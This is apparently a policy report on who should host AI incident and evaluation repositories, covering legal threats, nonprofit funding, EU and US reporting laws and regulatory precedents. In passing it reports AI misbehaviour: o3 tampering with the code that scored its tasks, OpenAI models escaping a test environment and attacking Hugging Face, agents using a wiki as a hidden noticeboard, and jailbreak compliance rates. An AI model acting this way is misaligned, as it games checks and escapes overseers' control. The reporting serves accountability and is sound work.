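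In January 2026, the security company HackerOne introduced a standard promise for companies to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to HackerOne, companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A host should therefore check which developers in its repository have adopted this or a similar promise, and whether it also protects accounts.

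Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices need a separate agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence or credibility. A developer has good reason to remove trade secrets and security details from a published result. The agreement should specify which kinds of detail the developer may remove, and the repository's entry should note any removal. A general right to approve the text would also let the developer remove the finding.

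### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Hosts of incident reports have to expect threats of defamation suits, in which someone claims that a false statement damaged their reputation. A publisher who repeats another person's defamatory statement can be liable for it under US and English law, even if the publisher adds "allegedly".

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided, but it does not cover what the host writes itself. A host like the AI Incident Database would therefore be better protected for a submitter's own text than for the title and description that its editors add. Whether Section 230 covers a summary that a language model writes for the host is unsettled.

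A weak claim can still ruin a small host that has to pay lawyers for two years. Many US states have laws against such suits, known as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). In California, a defendant sued over a statement on a public issue can ask for an early ruling, and the court dismisses the claim unless the plaintiff shows it will probably succeed. A defendant who wins this ruling can generally recover legal fees. Protection varies by state and there is no general federal anti-SLAPP law, so a host needs advice on where plaintiffs could sue it, as well as on the law where it has its office.

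Section 230 and anti-SLAPP laws offer little protection against a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that can be served on people who are not parties to a lawsuit. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the nonprofit Encode, one addressed to Encode and the other to him. Encode had helped draft SB 53 and had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said his organisation had received a nearly identical demand, which also covered its communications with journalists.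 At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to an NBC News count cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this and said they were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk, in which Encode had taken Musk's side. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said the aim was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in competitors. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected that "this doesn't seem great."

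OpenAI's question about funding was reasonable to ask of any organisation that criticises a company, and a host can answer it in advance by publishing its funders' names. Calvin and Johnston, however, describe demands that went well beyond funding. These nonprofits were advocates rather than repository hosts, but an incident repository may hold similar correspondence with former employees, some of whom wrote in confidence.

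The host should therefore decide what it needs to keep before anyone asks for its records, because deleting them may be unlawful once a legal demand arrives or a lawsuit is likely. If it has no reason to hold a submitter's name after checking a report, it can delete the name on a fixed schedule. Submitters also need to know whether the host would contest a subpoena in court and whether it would warn them before handing anything over.

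The costs can go beyond lawyers' fees. Landymore reports that, according to Johnston, insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after news coverage of its subpoena. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had filed his case too late, and that he said he would appeal. A host should check that its insurance covers responding to a subpoena as well as defending a suit, and ask what could stop the insurer from renewing.

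### Servers and ownership

A cloud company can take a repository offline for reasons unrelated to its contents, such as an automated fraud alert or an unpaid bill. The hosting contract will show how much notice the company must give. To check that the backup works, the host should periodically ask someone who doesn't work for the operator to rebuild the site from it on another provider's servers. This test often reveals practical problems, such as a web address registered in a former employee's name. If a developer's model sorts the entries, the host should also know how it would continue without that model.

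A sale can change the host's funders, managers and infrastructure at once. The risk is clearest for commercial platforms, as Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face in 2026 illustrates, but a nonprofit can also transfer a repository to another body. An irrevocable open licence lets others keep using the copies they already have. It does not protect unpublished material, such as the names of confidential submitters or test questions that the host has kept private. The submission terms should specify whether that material can pass to a buyer, and give submitters time to withdraw it first.

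## Judge a nonprofit host

A nonprofit has no shareholders and usually sells none of the products in its records, so it is an obvious candidate to host a repository. But it still needs money and has no legal power to demand information. The AI Incident Database has had trouble with funding and with getting information, as have Epoch AI and METR, two nonprofits that publish evaluation results.

### The AI Incident Database since 2018

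Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, started the collection in late 2018, as McGregor (2026) recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. It began as a spreadsheet. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit consortium of businesses and other institutions, helped him turn it into a public database and launched it in November 2020. At launch, the database held 1,174 articles about 77 incidents, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

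Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the Partnership's founders, so a body that AI companies had set up was hosting a record of AI failures. Incident 6 in the database is about Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter. Its low number suggests that the editors added it early, while the Partnership was the host. Microsoft's membership evidently did not keep it out, but this is weak evidence of independence because newspapers had covered Tay widely in 2016 and omitting it would have looked odd.

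In March 2022, after a fivefold increase in funding, the database got its own nonprofit host, the Responsible AI Collaborative, which advertised for staff in the AI Incident Database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022). By July it had eight full-time and part-time staff. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) lists four people working on the software and one database editor, as well as McGregor, Schwartz herself and an executive director.

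The arrangement changed again in February 2024. The Collaborative's board announced, in the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024), that the Digital Safety Research Institute would continue developing the code while the Collaborative remained steward of the data. The institute belongs to UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that grew out of the product-testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories. The AI Incident Database's list of contributors now places all four of the 2022 software staff under the institute. The Collaborative still hosts the database, but UL now helps run it, and the Collaborative would have to find and pay replacements if UL withdrew its engineers.

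The Collaborative's board has three voting members. Patrick Hall teaches machine learning at George Washington University and has contributed many incident reports. Heather Frase runs Veraitech and advises on testing AI systems. Kristian Hammond is a computer scientist at Northwestern University, where he founded a research centre with funding from Underwriters Laboratories. Their biographies list no current job at a major AI developer. All three work on AI testing, safety or risk management, so any professional interest they have in the records is probably in AI risk getting more attention. McGregor, the executive director, has no vote.

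The same list describes Helen Toner, an emeritus board member, as a director of OpenAI, although she left OpenAI's board in November 2023. She has no vote at the Collaborative either, so this error does little harm. But anyone checking a host for conflicts of interest depends on biographies like these, and an outdated one could just as easily omit a new conflict.

### One editor

The list names only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor. It credits Atherton with 3,336 reports. Anonymous submitters together come second, with 934. In May 2026 McGregor told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that the database held 6,173 reports. His slides, McGregor (2026), *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, credit the editing team's work to Atherton alone. If the list's counts date from about the same time as McGregor's total, Atherton, who also teaches English at Georgetown University,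 contributed more than half of the reports.

Relying on one editor means the same person has applied the same judgement to thousands of cases, but it leaves the host very exposed if that editor falls behind or leaves. Atherton wrote monthly roundups of new incidents for much of 2024, but each one in 2026 has covered three months. That may be a deliberate change of format, but an overworked editor would also publish less often. A successor could work from the database's published editorial manual, but someone would have to find and pay that person, and reports would pile up in the meantime.

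### What the accounts show

Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a summary of the Collaborative's tax filings and grants, lists a past grant of $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $100,000 grant to the Collaborative.

The tax filings are less helpful on spending. Cause IQ lists zero revenue, zero expenses and no employees for 2023, although the database was operating that year. This is because a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reports all of the Collaborative's expenses, according to filing text reproduced in Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative*. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and accounts for money on behalf of a smaller project. The arrangement is common and legal, but the sponsor's accounts may combine many projects. Anyone applying the previous section's funding calculation to the AI Incident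 Database would have to ask the Collaborative for the figures.

In January 2026, McGregor (2026) appealed for corporate sponsors, institutional support and individual gifts for the AI Incident Database in *Funding the AIID*. By then the database had over 5,000 reports, and more than 400,000 active users had visited in 2025. In November 2025, the servers sent out enough data to download the complete database nearly 80,000 times. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free, and hosting costs jumped. McGregor wondered whether some of the new users were AI agents. Because the database is free to use, new users raise its hosting costs without bringing in revenue.

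McGregor did not say how much the AI Incident Database costs or how much he hoped to raise. He called the post the first part of a series on funding, but the database's blog had no second part by mid-August.

McGregor also doubted that philanthropic money suits maintenance, and asked readers to contact him if he was wrong. Foundations often prefer new projects, and editing thousands of reports is routine work. But the funders described both of the grants above as being for maintaining the database. His argument makes more sense if he means that maintenance needs money every year, which a single grant can't provide, however large.

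### The sponsorship scheme

McGregor's preferred source is the governance, risk and compliance industry, which helps companies manage their legal and operational risks. The Collaborative is running a one-year trial with a small number of sponsors. The first, Trustible, sells software that companies use to track their AI systems. McGregor says sponsors get direct input into the database's development, early and guaranteed access to its data, brand partnerships, and unspecified "additional benefits".

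Trustible (2026) described the arrangement differently in its announcement. Its customers would see incident reports inside its software and receive alerts about the vendors, models and uses they track. The company would support the Collaborative's operations and do research with it, and the findings would be public. Trustible promised to have no role in editorial decisions, including which incidents the database records and how the editors evaluate them.

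That promise is compatible with "direct input" if the input concerns software features, but software features are hard to separate from editorial decisions. If sponsors asked for a severity score because their customers wanted to sort incidents by it, the editors would have to rate every incident, and the sponsors' request might change how dangerous a developer's products look. The Collaborative could clear this up by publishing the sponsorship agreement.

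A developer that paid for an incident database would want fewer and milder entries about itself, but Trustible has a different conflict of interest. Its software is easier to sell when incidents look frequent and serious, so it stands to gain if the database has a low threshold for including them. It would also benefit if editors concentrated on uses that companies pay to monitor, such as hiring software, rather than on harms that no company pays to track. But Trustible's customers use AI systems themselves, and if an entry named one of them as the organisation at fault, Trustible would have a reason to want the entry softened.

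Sponsors' early access would be a serious concern if the Collaborative delayed public entries so that sponsors could see them first, but it is a smaller one if sponsors merely receive data as soon as the editors finish it.

In August 2026 the database's blog published *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* by Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), an article about Trustible's product. Trustible uses a language model to write a short statement of what the AI system in each incident was meant to do, then uses software to compare that statement with customers' descriptions of their own systems. A company that uses one coding assistant can therefore learn from an incident involving another. The article identifies Trustible as a sponsor and states that the company did not pay for the article. It also warns that the lack of a match does not prove that a system is safe.

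Kornilova works for Trustible, and her co-authors are the database's only two listed incident editors. One of them, McGregor, is also the contact for potential sponsors. This leaves no intermediary between sponsors and editors, though it isn't evidence that an entry has changed to please a sponsor. The Collaborative may be too small to separate editing completely from dealing with sponsors. It could still assign one board member to handle sponsors' complaints about entries, and publish each complaint with its outcome.

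The scheme is still reasonable for a trial year. Compliance firms already build products on the records, and without sponsorship they would use the same data without paying. Trustible's co-founder, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, said the company's lists of risks and remedies "already draw heavily" on them. Several competing compliance firms are also safer funders than a developer whose products appear in the entries. Because anyone can download the whole database, outsiders can check whether sponsors' customers get gentler treatment. The scheme would be harder to defend if Trustible remained the only large sponsor and the Collaborative had no other regular income.

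### AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Incident Database has more resources than some similar collections. In 2024 CSET surveyed five collections, including AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database, and described the field as relying on reports from the public, volunteers who enter the data, and inconsistent donations. Frase, who co-wrote the survey, is now on the Collaborative's board.

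Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) in 2019, and it depends heavily on volunteers. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so a secretive or intrusive system can qualify because people object to it, even if no single harmful event has occurred. That makes AIAAIC useful for finding problems early, but a count of its entries can't be compared with a count of harms.

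The AI Vulnerability Database belongs to a nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which also relies on volunteers. It records weaknesses in models, datasets and systems, including ones that testers have demonstrated, so much of its content is closer to evaluation results than to incident reports. Its contributors need technical skill, whereas a careful newspaper reader can contribute to AIAAIC.

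A volunteer-run host is hard for a funder to threaten, since it has little funding to lose, but it can lose volunteers who get tired or find paid work. The number of people who added entries in the past three months is a better measure of either host than the total number of entries.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that developers could not train models on them. Leading models at the time solved fewer than 2%.

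On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved over 25% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper on FrontierMath thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation. Earlier versions of the paper had not mentioned OpenAI.

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the online forum LessWrong that many contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had told her they had not known that OpenAI had exclusive access to the benchmark, and that most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

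Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, replied on LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

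Epoch then published a fuller explanation. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was setting aside as an independent check. Epoch also promised to be more open with contributors about funding and data access.

A developer with the solutions can keep a verbal promise not to train on the problems and still test many versions of a model privately, choose the settings that score best and announce only that result. It can also measure its progress on a test that its competitors can't see. This doesn't show that OpenAI did either. Because such uses are possible, a repository should list a test's owner and anyone who had the answers, as well as its funder.

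Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI's was false, because OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier version of the model, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. But Epoch did publish an unwelcome result about the company that had paid for the benchmark, which counts in its favor as a host. Epoch handled the result better than it handled disclosure, and a reader who looked only at its contract would have missed that.

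Epoch AI's *Support Us* now lists its donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $451,000 the same month. Coefficient had also paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, two months after the dispute.

Donations from foundations and individuals can also bring in developers' interests indirectly. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He is also the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another Epoch donor, so he and the fund are related donors with a stake in AI. This does not mean he influences Epoch's findings, and he is known for supporting work on AI risk.

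### METR's rules on payment and access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and whether those abilities are dangerous. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Donors fund its work, and in 2024 they gave about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. But METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers.

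The rule on payment removes the pressure to win the next contract, but not the pressure to keep access to models. For its 2025 evaluation of o3, METR had access for about three weeks before the model's release. It still reported that o3 tried to cheat in 1 to 2% of its attempts at tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work.

Later in 2025, OpenAI gave METR more information for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR could see the reasoning that the model wrote out while working, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. Because this information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication, which METR disclosed in the report.

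A developer's right to approve the text is a warning sign under the test in the previous section, but METR's case shows why a capable evaluator might accept it. An outside report written without the extra information would have been independent, but METR could have said less in it about whether the model was hiding its abilities. The disclosure lets readers take the review into account, though they can't know what an unreviewed report would have contained.

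### What a nonprofit can publish and what it can't obtain

A nonprofit can name any company in an incident report, including a competitor of its sponsor, without waiting for a court or regulator to act. It can also describe failures in a government's own use of AI, which that government's agencies might be slow to publicise. OpenAI had little reason to advertise Epoch's score for o3 or METR's report of cheating.

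McGregor writes in his notes on the AI safety ecosystem that, after eight years, the network of companies and governments sharing incidents that he had hoped for has not appeared. He attributes the companies' silence largely to the fear of lawsuits. He advises them to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That may well make products safer, but the underlying reports would stay inside the company.

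McGregor points out that many companies already collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws without calling them incidents. A company might instead give a nonprofit monthly totals of these by product and type of problem, since totals reveal less about any one victim or cause. An evaluation nonprofit has a similar problem with unreleased models, because it can test only those the developer chooses to show it.

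The first weakness to look for in a nonprofit is a shortage of people. If one editor handled nearly all of the last fifty entries, it matters who would take over if that editor left, and whether there is money to pay them. Outdated biographies and a growing queue of submissions are signs of the same shortage. Financial weakness can be harder to see from outside, as with the Collaborative's zeros, so a host that uses a fiscal sponsor should publish its own budget.

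FrontierMath suggests also asking whether a host has signed a contract that forbids it to name a funder. A host with such a contract can't admit this when asked, but a host without one can say so in writing every year. If it declines one year, its contributors have a reason to ask why before they send anything else.

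## Judge a regulator or other government body as host

A government can order a developer to hand over information that a nonprofit can only request. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents to an official body, but none of these laws requires that body to publish the individual reports. Judging a government host therefore requires checking what it releases as well as what it can collect.

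### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

The current text of *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires a company that puts an AI system on the market to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. This authority is the national body that enforces product rules. The company must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission immediately.

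The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed who receives some of these reports. They go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, with exceptions mainly for regulated products and some public-sector uses. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool that used its own model, it would report to the AI Office, while a small firm selling a hiring tool that used OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. A repository for the whole EU would need records from both the AI Office and the national authorities.

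The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it belongs to a different chapter, which is not among the exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed too, so companies will probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

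Even then, many systems will be exempt. The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company can keep selling new units of an exempt model if it doesn't change the design. A low number of reports in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that high-risk AI is safe.

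Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must already report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, according to act legal: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Providers then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

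### What the public learned about three incidents

Little of this reporting reaches the public, as OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission but gave no details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. By then the public knew about the attack because Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI had acknowledged its role five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

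The second case involved a German wiki for software developers. Four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used it as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after the researchers found it.

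OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, which involved RubyGems, a software package distribution service. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

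In all three cases, journalists had to ask the Commission whether a report existed. A public list of developers' names, incident dates and report dates would have shown this without revealing any secrets. The AI Office may eventually publish more. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, according to Euronews, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached.

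### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents to the office.

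From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will give developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An earlier version covered only incidents linked to critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version uses California's definition instead, so developers can use one test of what counts as an incident in both states, though they still have to meet two deadlines.

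| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Made public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, high-risk systems** | National authority or AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish reports | Trade secrets and other confidential business information |
| **EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk** | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | No duty to publish reports | As above |
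| **California, SB 53** | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | The reports themselves |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual report by the office | At least trade secrets, under the state's freedom of information law |

### What a reporting law would need to add

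These laws were written to inform officials. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says Article 73 aims to give market surveillance authorities an early warning system and to establish clear accountability for providers. Neither aim requires a public record. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded SB 53, similarly expected incident reports to help existing regulators address the risks and find gaps in their own authority.

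Confidentiality rules also limit what officials can release. *Article 78* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They can still publish an edited account, but Article 73 doesn't require them to publish anything, and the company may complain if they publish too much.

Evaluation results get similar treatment. Under the EU code of practice, developers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments keep a register of advanced models that includes the results of developers' own tests. Governments would run the register directly, with minimal outsourcing,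 but keep it "pragmatically confidential". A regulator might find such a register very useful, but a customer choosing between two models could not consult it.

The AI Act does provide for a largely public database of high-risk systems, so there is a precedent for requiring one by law. To create one for incidents, a legislature would have to list the fields that are public by default and order the recipient of the reports to publish an entry for each by a fixed date. The EU's reporting form for general-purpose models would be a good starting point for the list. The model's name, the dates, the type of harm and the provider's response could usually go online within weeks. The chain of events might have to wait until the provider had fixed the fault, and raw logs might never be suitable for publication.

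The law should also make companies justify each redaction and set a date for reviewing it, since a detail that would help an attacker now may be harmless months later. The recipient needs money for editors, because the engineers and lawyers who investigate incidents will have little time to correct old entries.

### US crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US road-safety regulator, has built a public repository from compulsory crash reports. In June 2021, it ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles or cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Anyone can download the reports as tables.

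The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. It listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving self-driving vehicles, 62 of them Waymo's. NHTSA warned readers not to rank companies by these totals. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, so Tesla learns of crashes that other manufacturers may never hear about. The tables also don't show how many miles each company's vehicles drove.

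Companies can claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Suppose a robotaxi hits a parked lorry in heavy rain and the company claims confidentiality for all three. The public entry would still give the date, city, speed and injuries, but a reader could not tell whether the company should have kept the car off the road in that weather, or whether the same software had caused an earlier crash.

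Waymo has generally left its written accounts of crashes public, but Tesla withheld its accounts of its 2025 robotaxi crashes in Austin. This puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because journalists can quote its accounts but have nothing comparable from Tesla. An organization hosting AI incident reports could avoid this by writing a short public account whenever a company withholds its own.

NHTSA can also punish a misleading report. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, separately, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

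The reporting rules come from an agency order, which is easier to change than a statute. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to end the requirement. Tesla opposed the requirement, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been one of Trump's largest donors. NHTSA kept the order but loosened it in June 2025. Companies now had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reportable consequence was a vehicle needing a tow. A fall in reported crashes after that date may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

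### The FDA's hidden device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept many reports about medical devices out of its public repository. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. Most of these reports go into MAUDE, a public database that McKernon and colleagues cite as one precedent for an AI register.

From the late 1990s, however, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. It stored the summaries in an internal database that doctors and patients could not search. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had been added to the database since 2016. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA in 2016, told her he had not known about the programme.

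Surgical staplers show how much this distorted the public record. For 2016, MAUDE had 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal database had nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who searched MAUDE would have seen fewer than one in 100 of that year's stapler reports, with no sign that the rest existed.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released its records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents over two decades. In 2021, it placed surgical staplers for internal use under stricter rules.

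The FDA had a reasonable motive for accepting summaries, since thousands of near-identical reports take up staff time that could go to new problems. But it didn't need to keep the summaries from the public. Under a separate programme that began in 2018, manufacturers' summaries of malfunctions appear in MAUDE.

AI regulators may face the same temptation. The EU code of practice already lets providers group similar incidents into one report. If the AI Office ever publishes these reports, each entry should show how many incidents it covers. Any host that grants exemptions should list them, with the number of reports it has received under each. If a note beside the 84 stapler reports had said that 10,000 more were held elsewhere, readers would have known to ask for them.

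### What government evaluators publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests on AI models, but neither is a regulator. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of NIST, in the US Department of Commerce. Decisions on publication are therefore made inside departments run by politicians, and no statute requires either body to publish its results.

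AISI has not always named the models it tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours, so readers learned about AI in general but not about any particular product. That November and December, AISI and its US counterpart published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These reports named the models and described their performance on biological, cyber and software tasks.

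The developers had given access voluntarily. AISI said in 2024 that it would publish selected results and hold back proprietary or security-sensitive material. Holding back results is sensible for a test of weapons knowledge, but readers can't tell whether the institute left out a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. A list of every model tested, with a reason for each missing report, would make that easier to judge.

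Even a body with legal powers can have difficulty getting access to AI models. According to Swissinfo, in July 2026 Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency analyse its Mythos model but was still negotiating with the Commission over how the Commission could test it. The AI Office gained the power to request access to advanced models a few days later.

Both institutes have changed their names and priorities. In February 2025, the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. If a repository relied on the institute for its results, a lack of findings on bias after that date would not mean that models had become fairer.

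In June 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute. He complained that national security had become a pretext for censorship and regulation, and told the institute to assess foreign AI systems and oppose unnecessary foreign regulation of US technology. The following month, the White House's AI Action Plan called for testing whether Chinese models followed Communist Party positions.

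CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Lutnick presented the findings as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The figures may well be right, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests because DeepSeek releases its models' weights. Selective publication is the greater concern, because if the government publishes critical reports on foreign models but handles American ones mostly through private cooperation, its collection will make foreign models look worse even when every test is accurate.

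The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network's ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the tests. They have not agreed on what information evaluators should share or withhold.

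### Powers, money and changes of government

A government's strongest advantage as a host is its power to obtain evidence. For the AI systems it supervises, including high-risk ones, the EU's AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records and order access to the system. If the company refuses, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office can also order the company to keep relevant data, which would stop a developer from deleting logs after 30 days during an investigation. However, it may use this information only for the purposes of the EU AI Act, so a public repository would need a clear legal basis to receive any of it.

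Lawsuits are also less of a threat. People cannot sue the US federal government for libel, so a federal host could describe an accusation against a developer without the insurance problems that a small nonprofit faces. It might still have to defend a decision to release confidential information.

A publicly funded host doesn't need to seek sponsors, but politicians decide how much money it gets. The EU's 2026 amendments promise the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but don't name a sum. A legislature could give a repository more financial security by funding it for several years at a time.

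A new government may stop maintaining a repository. In May 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration announced that it would no longer update its database of weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion each. Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the scientist who had led the work and relaunched the database that October. It could do this because the old records were public and the new ones could come from available data. A nonprofit could copy a government's AI incident records in the same way, but it could not make developers keep sending reports.

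### Reports that reflect badly on the regulator

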